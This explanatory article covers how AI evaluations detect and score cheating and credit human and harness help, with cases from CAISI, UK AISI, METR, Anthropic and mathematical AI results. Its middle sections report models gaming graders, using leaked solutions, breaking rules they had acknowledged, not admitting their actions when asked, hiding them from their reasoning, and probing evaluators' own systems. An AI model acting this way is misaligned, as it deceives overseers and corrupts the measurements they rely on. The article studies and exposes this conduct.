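People can remove an AI reviewer's false alarms, but they cannot add the cases it never flagged. Suppose they reject every false alarm, and the reviewer flags a share s of the real cases. Then:

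real cases = confirmed cases / s

If the reviewer catches 80% of cases and people confirm 40, the true number is 50 and the reviewer missed ten. Evaluators can estimate the catch rate by testing the reviewer on cases that people have already found by hand. But those cases are probably the easiest to notice. If so, the estimated rate is too high, and even the corrected count is too low.

Incidents in AI test runs can stay hidden for months. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. A fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, according to The Next Web's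 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review, still far more than people could read.

### CAISI's audit

In December 2025 CAISI published the results of a search through its old test transcripts. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers have set it up. They distinguish two kinds:

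- Solution contamination is the use of information that the testers did not intend the agent to have, such as a published solution.
- In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing what the task was meant to require.

Cutting off web access prevents much solution contamination, but not all of it, because test files can also contain answers by mistake. It does little to prevent grader gaming, which exploits weaknesses in the scoring.

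| Benchmark | Task | Kind of cheating | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security puzzles from past competitions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in open-source software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in open-source software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Exploiting known software weaknesses | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

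CAISI labelled all these figures as lower bounds. They rest on few cases, and human reviewers confirmed every successful one. The reviewers confirmed four on Cybench, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each attempted 498 tasks once, they found two cases of solution contamination, both by o3, and five of grader gaming, all by o4-mini.

An average over several models can hide a larger effect on one of them. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so they were 0.2% of the five models' 2,490 runs but 1% of o4-mini's. Marking them wrong would lower only o4-mini's score, by a percentage point. A change of that size could reverse the order of two models with similar results.

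The much higher rate on CVE-Bench is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one task instead of solving it, and no guess succeeded. But the audit is weak evidence that models disobey instructions, because CAISI's instructions had not always forbidden what it later counted as cheating. The audit is also a poor basis for ranking models, because CAISI originally ran the tests for other purposes, and the choice of models and the number of attempts varied between benchmarks.

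### Attempts to cheat in the UK institute's tests

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, analyses attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system while following rules about what it may do. UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task or against the rules. This label did not necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive.

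All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

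The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance could have moved it by about three percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. In that case, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is still probably too large for chance to explain.

These rates are much higher than those in CAISI's audit, but CAISI's percentages cover only the runs in which cheating produced a solution, and UK AISI tested newer models on different tasks. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised those scores.

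UK AISI counted the attempts with an AI monitor. It tested the monitor on examples that people had found, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It described the rates as lower bounds because the monitor could have missed some attempts, though any remaining false alarms would make the rates too high. If the monitor caught 83% of cases, as Wang and colleagues' detector of leaked answers did when they checked it by hand, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17%.

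UK AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model reported the action but said it was allowed, which UK AISI thought might be a genuine misunderstanding. Pupils who misunderstood the coursework rules could likewise sign their declarations in good faith.

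Many models write out some of their reasoning as they work, but this was not a reliable guide either. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed many cheating attempts that were visible in the record of the model's actions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

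UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thought the details of training mattered more. Five models from two developers are too few to settle the question. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment with a different result, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common benchmarks so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

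UK AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI thought it could have succeeded against less secure systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

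### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

When reviewers find a run in which the model broke the rules, they have to decide how to score it. The choice matters little when such runs are rare, but it completely changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

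chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a time horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1, for example, a model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks in June, before the model's release. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task did not allow.

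| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers leave those runs out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With b equal to 1, these rates imply time horizons of about 11, 32 and 64 hours. The way testers count cheating affects the estimate especially strongly when a model cheats on long tasks, because results on those tasks largely determine where the curve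 falls to 50%.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting confidence interval extended up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours was far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Even the lowest figure depended on how well METR had detected cheating, since every undetected case would count as a success.

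Each scoring rule also assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed, and counting it as success assumes the model would have succeeded. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes they were otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful if the model mainly cheated when it was stuck.

For someone who needs a model to follow instructions, a run in which the model broke them is a failure, regardless of what it could have done. But a tester who wants to measure the most a model can do could underestimate its ability by scoring those runs as failures.

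METR had no reliable figure of its own, so it based its judgement on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. This evidence was less independent than METR's own test would have been, because some of it came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

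METR also thought the harness's instructions and the exact wording of a task could affect the rate of detected cheating, so the same model might break the rules less often in a different test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

### Corrected scores on BrowseComp

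Like Han and colleagues, Anthropic blocked leaked answers and reran the affected questions, in this case to correct one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had reported scores for a single agent and for a group in which one agent divided each question among several others, which did the searching.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected both scores after an improved detection system flagged answers that the original one had missed.

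| | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Newly flagged answers | 11 | 3 |
| Treatment | Rerun with the leaks blocked; 8 still correct | All marked wrong without a rerun |
| Corrected score | 86.57% | 83.73% |

Each correction removed three right answers, lowering the score by 0.24 percentage points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong without rerunning them, the multi-agent score would have fallen to 85.94%, a drop more than three times as large. So even when a transcript contains a leaked answer, the model might have been able to answer the question without it.

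The three wrong answers in the rerun don't prove that the agents had needed the leaks, either. The multi-agent setup gets about 13% of all BrowseComp questions wrong, so one or two errors in 11 would be normal even if the leaks had made no difference.

The single-agent correction may have lowered the score too much. If the same proportion of the three answers had been correct again on a rerun, two would have stayed correct and the score would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent arrangement, so its other single-agent results may still include leaked answers.

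In February, a similar correction had lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic had blocked known sources of leaks for that test. Another Claude model reviewed every transcript, and people checked the ones it flagged. This first review still missed three cases that the improved system later caught.

Rerunning 11 questions takes little effort compared with repeating a long software task many times. Before rerunning METR's tasks, testers would also have to close each loophole, and a model that had found one might find another.

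## Help from people and surrounding software in results credited to AI

A transcript covers only the run itself, so it may not show that a person chose a problem the model was likely to solve, rewrote it in a form the model could handle, or kept only the best of 20 answers. Mathematics has good examples of such help, because mathematicians can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about who deserves credit for it.

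### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind tested two AI systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported scores high enough for a gold medal.

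| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Time | Two to three days of computation | Contestants' time limit | Contestants' time limit |
| Form of the questions | Preprocessed by hand | Official wording | Same conditions as contestants |

Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports the times, and Marcus reports the preprocessing in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* OpenAI also said, in the announcement quoted in *openai claims imo gold medal*, that its model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

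The score rose by only one problem between the two years, but the conditions changed a lot. In 2024 the systems ran far past the time limit, and people had to prepare the questions. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so someone has to restate each problem as code. A careless translation can give away part of the answer. If the problem is to find the largest possible number and the translator writes "prove that the largest number is 12", the system no longer has to find the 12.

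The seven extra points are also hard to interpret because the exam varies so much from year to year. *IMO 2025* (2025), a post by one of the contest's graders, makes this point. It also objects to claims that the AI answers were "officially graded", arguing that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from using the contest's own marking process.

Even a perfect marker could confirm only that the proofs were right. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and "whether there was any human involvement". Readers had to rely on the companies for those details.

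The two gold-medal systems were clearly much stronger than the models then on sale. Marcus described a separate test on the same problems in which Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points and four other public models averaged no more than 7. But Google's entry was a custom research model, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and OpenAI's was an experimental model that the company said was not built for the IMO. Outsiders could not tell how much of the difference came from better models and how much from running them for longer or in greater numbers.

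### Choosing the best of many attempts

Terence Tao, a mathematician and IMO gold medalist, responded to the 2025 results by pointing out that what AI can do depends on how people test it. The number of attempts can make a large difference. Scientific American notes that AI systems often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. It compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution, which would probably raise human scores too. A system could do this and still meet every condition OpenAI announced, since those conditions covered time, tools and the form of the questions.

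If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and its tries are independent, then:

chance that at least one of n tries is right = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each of ten independent tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 89%. But someone or something still has to recognise a correct answer. Choosing at random among the ten would be right only 20% of the time. If a judge picks a correct answer three-quarters of the time when there is one, the system scores 67%.

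What the score measures therefore depends on who judges the attempts. If the model grades its own attempts, its judgement is part of the ability being tested, and the extra attempts raise the computing bill. If a mathematician reads all ten and submits the best, the score includes the mathematician's judgement. Lean can judge proofs without any mathematical insight because it automatically rejects every faulty one. This is one reason AI developers find it so useful for problems that people can state exactly in code.

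Companies also choose which results to announce. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000, so it produced a result for roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Solving over 200 open problems is still extraordinary, but readers who saw only the papers might assume that the model could solve most problems of this kind. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the problems, so readers cannot check whether the other prompts contained a mathematical hint.

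Tao made the same complaint about AI mathematics more generally in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists his other objections, which include undisclosed costs, uncertainty about how much guidance mathematicians gave, and solutions that may partly exist in earlier papers. Their benchmark addresses most of these. It has 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and every model gets the same harness, a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models tested solved none.

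*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) also reports failures. Its agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). The similar percentages for the two sets of Erdős problems do not mean that the two systems were equally good, because Bloom chose his 68 for their interest and difficulty, and they were still open in August 2026, after AI had solved some others.

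### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

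The Lean code settles whether the proof is correct, but not who had the ideas. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, treats the human contribution as a question that needs separate evidence. In this case, most of the evidence is Alpöge's own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since his student days, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He describes combining two different ideas that he had seen work together in a simpler "toy setting", then guiding the work towards a similar situation in number theory. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His main example is Claude's suggestion that, for a sum of length X, they use a chain of √X operations called theta lifts, so a sum of length one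 million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions as striking as this one. He also admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

| Stage | Who did it, according to published accounts |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge |
| Finding an approach | Alpöge, with Claude; his timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October |
| Working out the argument | Mostly Claude towards the end |
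| Writing it in Lean | Alpöge and Claude |
| Checking the Lean code | Independent mathematicians, using several proof-checking programs |
| Explaining the proof | Still in progress, by mathematicians who are also using AI |

The timeline covers six weeks, ending on 16 November, though Alpöge and Claude had been working together for longer. It lists OpenAI's result as a starting point, so the proof also drew on published work from a rival company.

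Much of the human work came after the proof was finished. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and checked the proof with a second, independently written program, which found no errors. He has also drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in more familiar mathematics but does not yet prove them. Explaining the argument is itself a substantial job. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts said that they could not understand the outline in Alpöge's announcement and that only the Lean code had persuaded them to take it seriously.

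According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Marcus (2026) goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, arguing that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's account is good evidence that he guided the work, but weaker evidence that Claude needed him to. To test that, someone would have to give the same model the problem without his ideas, and then perhaps with only the first.

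A single failed run would not show that Claude was unable to find a proof alone. If it had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 20 separate attempts would all fail 36% of the time. The experiment would also need a version of Claude trained before the announcement and without web access, since newer models may have learned the argument from the published proof.

"Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" is therefore a fair description. The claim that Claude can prove it alone is still untested, even if the proof is correct.

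### What "autonomous" can mean

Developers of mathematical AI often call a result autonomous even when people helped before or after the model did the mathematics. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two projects that used Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. In one, the researchers asked it to calculate quantities called eigenweights for a family of mathematical structures, and it produced the mathematical content of a paper without human intervention. In the other, Aletheia worked through 700 open problems and narrowed them down, and experts then judged whether its answers were correct and new. It solved four autonomously with solutions that nobody appeared to have recorded before.

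The word accurately describes the reasoning in both projects, but people chose the question in the first, and experts separated the four new solutions from the rest in the second. Someone with no mathematical training could have obtained the same four proofs from Aletheia without knowing which of its solutions to trust.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes levels of autonomy for AI, the highest of which is level 4, "AI as Research Associate". At this level, the researcher brings an idea and outlines a plan, with goals, constraints, approaches already tried and promising directions. The agent fills in the details and works through them. The researcher reviews results along the way, steers the agent, verifies the outcome and decides what is worth publishing.

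This scheme is a poor guide to what the model contributed, though it may help people plan a project. The initial idea can be anything from partial results to "simply a well-posed question", so a mathematician who supplies half the argument and one who types a single sentence could both report level 4. A description of who did what at each stage, as in the table for the Riemann hypothesis, is much more informative than a single number.

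Other systems are not presented as autonomous. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a workbench based on Google's Gemini models, in which a coordinating agent divides the work among other agents and a mathematician can redirect them at any time. A good result from it would be evidence that mathematicians and AI work well together. Its designers wanted this kind of collaboration and thought earlier tools lacked it.

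The names on a paper also do little to show how much help the AI had. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI lists itself as the author of its recent mathematical results, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which asks authors to disclose their use of AI but to reserve credit and responsibility for people. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, though one of the declaration's authors says some mathematicians are hiding their use of it. Hexagon, a new website for research papers, asks contributors how much of the paper they understand.

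### Taking people out of the test

The First Proof project shows how testers can learn more about human involvement by changing who runs the test. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions with AI. Participants ran their own systems, so the organisers could not confirm whether a mathematician had helped. The organisers also did not grade the solutions.

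For the second set of problems, the organisers did all the testing themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, explain that this was the only way to have total clarity about prompts and human interaction. Each of the four systems received ten problems and had 24 hours to answer them, with no further instructions. The organisers ran each system on a rented computer they controlled, and expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

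Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. Some doubt about the second round is reasonable because the systems still had an outgoing internet connection to reach the AI models and fetch papers. GCSE teachers had a similar doubt about work done under supervision.

People still helped by choosing the problems. Each one had a known proof of at most eight pages, so no system was given a problem that was impossible or required an unmanageably long proof. The organisers also tried the problems on several AI models beforehand. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of those models solved any of the ten remaining problems in these trials.

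The same model can score very differently depending on the choice of problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in a third round in October 2026. On FrontierMath Erdős, it solved 3%. Neither test allowed human guidance during the run, but First Proof's problems all had short solutions that someone had already found, while the Erdős problems were unsolved.

Some of the published answers also drew on earlier mathematicians' work. Three systems solved a geometry problem in the second round by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a related problem. Several solutions reused the contributor's terminology and labels, in places line by line, without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that referees would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. Mathematicians adapt each other's proofs all the time, so these solutions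 still show a useful ability, but they are weaker evidence that the systems can invent an approach. Another second-round problem provides better evidence of that, because one system solved it with a novel method that impressed the referees.

### What the harness contributes

A result produced without human help during the run can still reflect the work people did on the harness. First Proof's third round compared GPT-6 Astra, given only a prompt, with harnesses that included ProofCouncil, which an academic team built.

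| System | AI models used | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | One | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | Five, from three companies | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| Humanize | One (Kimi K3, which anyone can download) | None | About $2,000 |

The list of models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra at about 52 times the cost. Its nine correct answers should be credited to the whole combination rather than to any one of its five models. The comparison does not show whether the harness, the additional models or the extra computing made the difference. An elaborate harness does not guarantee success either. Humanize cost slightly more than ProofCouncil, but all its answers contained major errors.

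Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but no system solved all ten. "AI solved every problem" would be true of the systems as a group, just as a class can answer every exam question between them without any pupil getting full marks.

A simpler harness sometimes does almost as well. Chaudhuri reports that a basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, could repeat the main agent's successes on the Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. On those problems, the better harness mainly saved money, and most of the ability to find a proof came from the model and the Lean checker.

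More seriously, a harness can give the model the answer. Some harnesses add a file of notes to the model's instructions at the start of each task. If a developer practises on a public benchmark and saves lessons in that file, including solutions to some of the test tasks, the model reads a solution in the real test and follows it. The score goes up, but a reviewer looking for rule-breaking by the model would find none, because it has not searched for the answer, exploited a bug or disobeyed any instruction.

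A teacher can put a pupil in the same position by handing out a writing frame that contains most of the essay. The pupil may have broken no rule, but the mark is still misleading. The notes in the harness would also count as contamination under CAISI's definition, even though the model did nothing wrong.

Help from the harness, the software surrounding a model, may be harder to notice than help from people. If the transcript records only what the model did, the reader sees a confident solution with no sign of where it came from, so a reviewer also needs the instructions and files that the harness supplied. Schools had to record unusual help from teachers for a similar reason. In First Proof's second round, the organisers required a log of everything that went into and came out of each system's models, and permission to publish the system's code. The problems were also unpublished, so developers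 had no solutions to put in the harness's notes.

When the tasks are public, testers can remove the suspicious notes and run the same model again. A large fall in its score would suggest that the notes had contained answers, though they might also have contained legitimate advice about using the tools. Testers could separate the two effects by deleting only the material about particular tasks. Someone buying the complete product gets the general advice too, so the score with that advice is the relevant one for them. The task solutions would help that buyer only if their problems happened to be the ones in the benchmark.

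## Setting and reporting the conditions of an AI evaluation

Testers can prevent some of these disputes by deciding beforehand what help a system may use and publishing that decision with the score. They often do neither, and CAISI has complained that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. The GCSE rules dealt separately with setting a task, taking it and marking it, and each stage has an equivalent in a test of AI.

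| Stage | What schools and exam boards had to decide | What AI testers have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Who wrote the task and how often it changed | Who chooses the tasks, and whether the model or its developer could have seen them |
| Taking | Supervision, notes, internet, group work and teachers' advice | Tools, websites, files, human help, time, computing budget and attempts |
| Marking | Who marked the work and how much to deduct for extra help | How to score the answers, and what to do with runs that broke the rules |

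### Who chooses the tasks

A company that tests its own model is in a similar position to a teacher whose school depends on the results, because it can choose which benchmarks to report. The Chinese company DeepSeek published results that put its V4 model close to the leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI fixed its own list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and the model did worse on some that DeepSeek had not reported. One was PortBench, a software engineering test whose tasks are not public. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, the model may have seen public test questions in training, or the benchmarks may measure different abilities.

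The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI, has since started a testing programme with its own private data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST's use of its own test data is close to high control of task setting in a GCSE, where the exam board wrote the tasks.

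Outsiders cannot check private tasks for mistakes or loopholes. CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts for a representative selection of tasks and keeping the rest private. It also suggests that benchmark designers release worked solutions only on request, since other testers need them to check transcripts but an agent could find them if they were on the open web. Tasks are harder to keep private when testers can reach a model only through its developer's servers, because they have to send the questions there.

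### CAISI's rules on internet access

CAISI based its policy on how agents in its old transcripts had used the internet. They had mostly installed software packages, which are ready-made code. In cybersecurity tests, they had also read manuals and used FactorDB, a website that lists the factors of large numbers and can help solve cryptography puzzles.

CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install packages and visit websites on an approved list. CAISI plans to keep checking which sites agents try to reach, so that it can adjust the list if it blocks too much or too little.

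Because agents can also cheat offline, CAISI recommends deleting records that reveal a solution and preventing agents from editing the files used to score them. It also suggests keeping some of the scoring checks hidden. An agent might write a program that returns the right output only for the examples it can see, and a hidden check with different numbers would expose this.

### Rules that are too strict

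CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. On CVE-Bench, where agents exploit known software weaknesses, it had told them to use only the supplied files and machines and not to look up anything more about the weakness. CAISI did not really object to agents downloading the target program's source code, because human researchers often do that, so the new rule allows it. Agents still may not look up detailed analyses of the weakness or code that exploits it. Under a second new rule, an agent fails if it produces the required result without using the weakness described in the task, for example by crashing the server in some other way.

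The old rule illustrates CAISI's warning that overly strict rules can understate a model's ability. Suppose two models can each solve 50 of 100 tasks with the source code and 30 without it. Under the old rule, a model that obeyed would score 30%. One that ignored the rule would score 50% if nobody checked, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it was more capable. Both models would score 50% under the new rule.

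CAISI advises stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce", in labelled blocks that contain no hints about the task. The clearer wording also helped the AI reviewers of CAISI's transcripts raise fewer false alarms.

### Whether clear rules reduce cheating

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such rules on 22 models. Each model attempted 23 security puzzles from Cybench under three sets of instructions, with web access, the same harness and a limit of 30 minutes per puzzle. The first set did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the third listed banned actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers checked every transcript with an AI judge and a keyword search, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

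The table's last three columns show the share of puzzles solved under three ways of scoring cheating. The last two are calculated from the study's counts.

| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Cheating counts as failure | Runs with cheating left out | Every correct answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules about cheating | 33.0% | 26.1% | 38.9% | 41.5% |
| Short rule | 18.6% | 36.0% | 44.3% | 42.2% |
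| List of banned actions | 8.5% | 34.4% | 37.6% | 36.6% |

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly because the model cheated so often. Here, the three scoring methods give results 15 percentage points apart with no rules and three points apart with the strictest rules, so the choice of scoring method matters much less when the rules are clear.

The models also solved more puzzles honestly when they had rules. With no rules, Claude Opus 4.8 got 19 puzzles right but cheated on 11 of them. With the short rule, it got 20 right without cheating. Counting the 11 puzzles it cheated on as failures gave it a score of eight without rules, which greatly understated what it could do.

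With the list of banned actions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 14 puzzles. The rules could have been too strict, but the low score could also be due to chance, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's total by about four puzzles, and among 22 models, one could easily change by more.

Even under the strictest rules, eight models got at least one right answer by cheating. Runs with cheating through web search fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents looked for answers in the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Written rules are easy to add to technical barriers but cannot replace them.

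CAISI recommends matching enforcement to how often agents break the rules. If violations are rare, people can find and discard the affected runs afterwards. If they are common, testers can add an AI judge to the scoring system to mark those runs as failures automatically.

### What to publish

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, with internet access, while other testers ran it offline. It discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. It now wants benchmark designers to specify which tools an agent should have and which rules its instructions should contain, so that everyone runs the same test.

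Published transcripts also let outsiders recheck a result. When users of SWE-bench Verified found that agents could look up later versions of the software, they could check the public records to see how this had affected the published rankings. Testers who cannot release transcripts, perhaps because the tasks are private, can still publish their settings and how they looked for cheating.

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026, has separate parts on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI research systems, recommends reporting the claim the test is meant to support, the version of the data, the scoring method and the circumstances in which the result applies.

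Even the way testers reach a model can matter. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about safety and social bias to GPT-5.3 Instant, both on the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface. The website can add its own instructions and moderation. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points, but on one of the two benchmarks, turning on web search changed which of the two routes scored higher. A report that names only the model therefore leaves out how testers reached it, which can affect the score.

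### One research agent under four conditions

Suppose testers want to measure the effect of each kind of help. They give an agent 200 research questions from a public benchmark, and it gives one final answer to each. The agent can take the same test four times because it keeps no memory of earlier runs. Only the tools and their description change between runs, while the model, harness and limits stay the same.

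| Condition (invented scores) | What the agent can use | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | What the model learned in training | 48 | 24% |
| Fixed collection | 100,000 stored documents, with evidence for every answer | 120 | 60% |
| Filtered web | The live web, with known copies of the benchmark blocked | 104 | 52% |
| Open web | The live web with nothing blocked | 116 | 58% |

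The gains are differences between these scores:

gain from the fixed collection = 60 − 24 = 36 points

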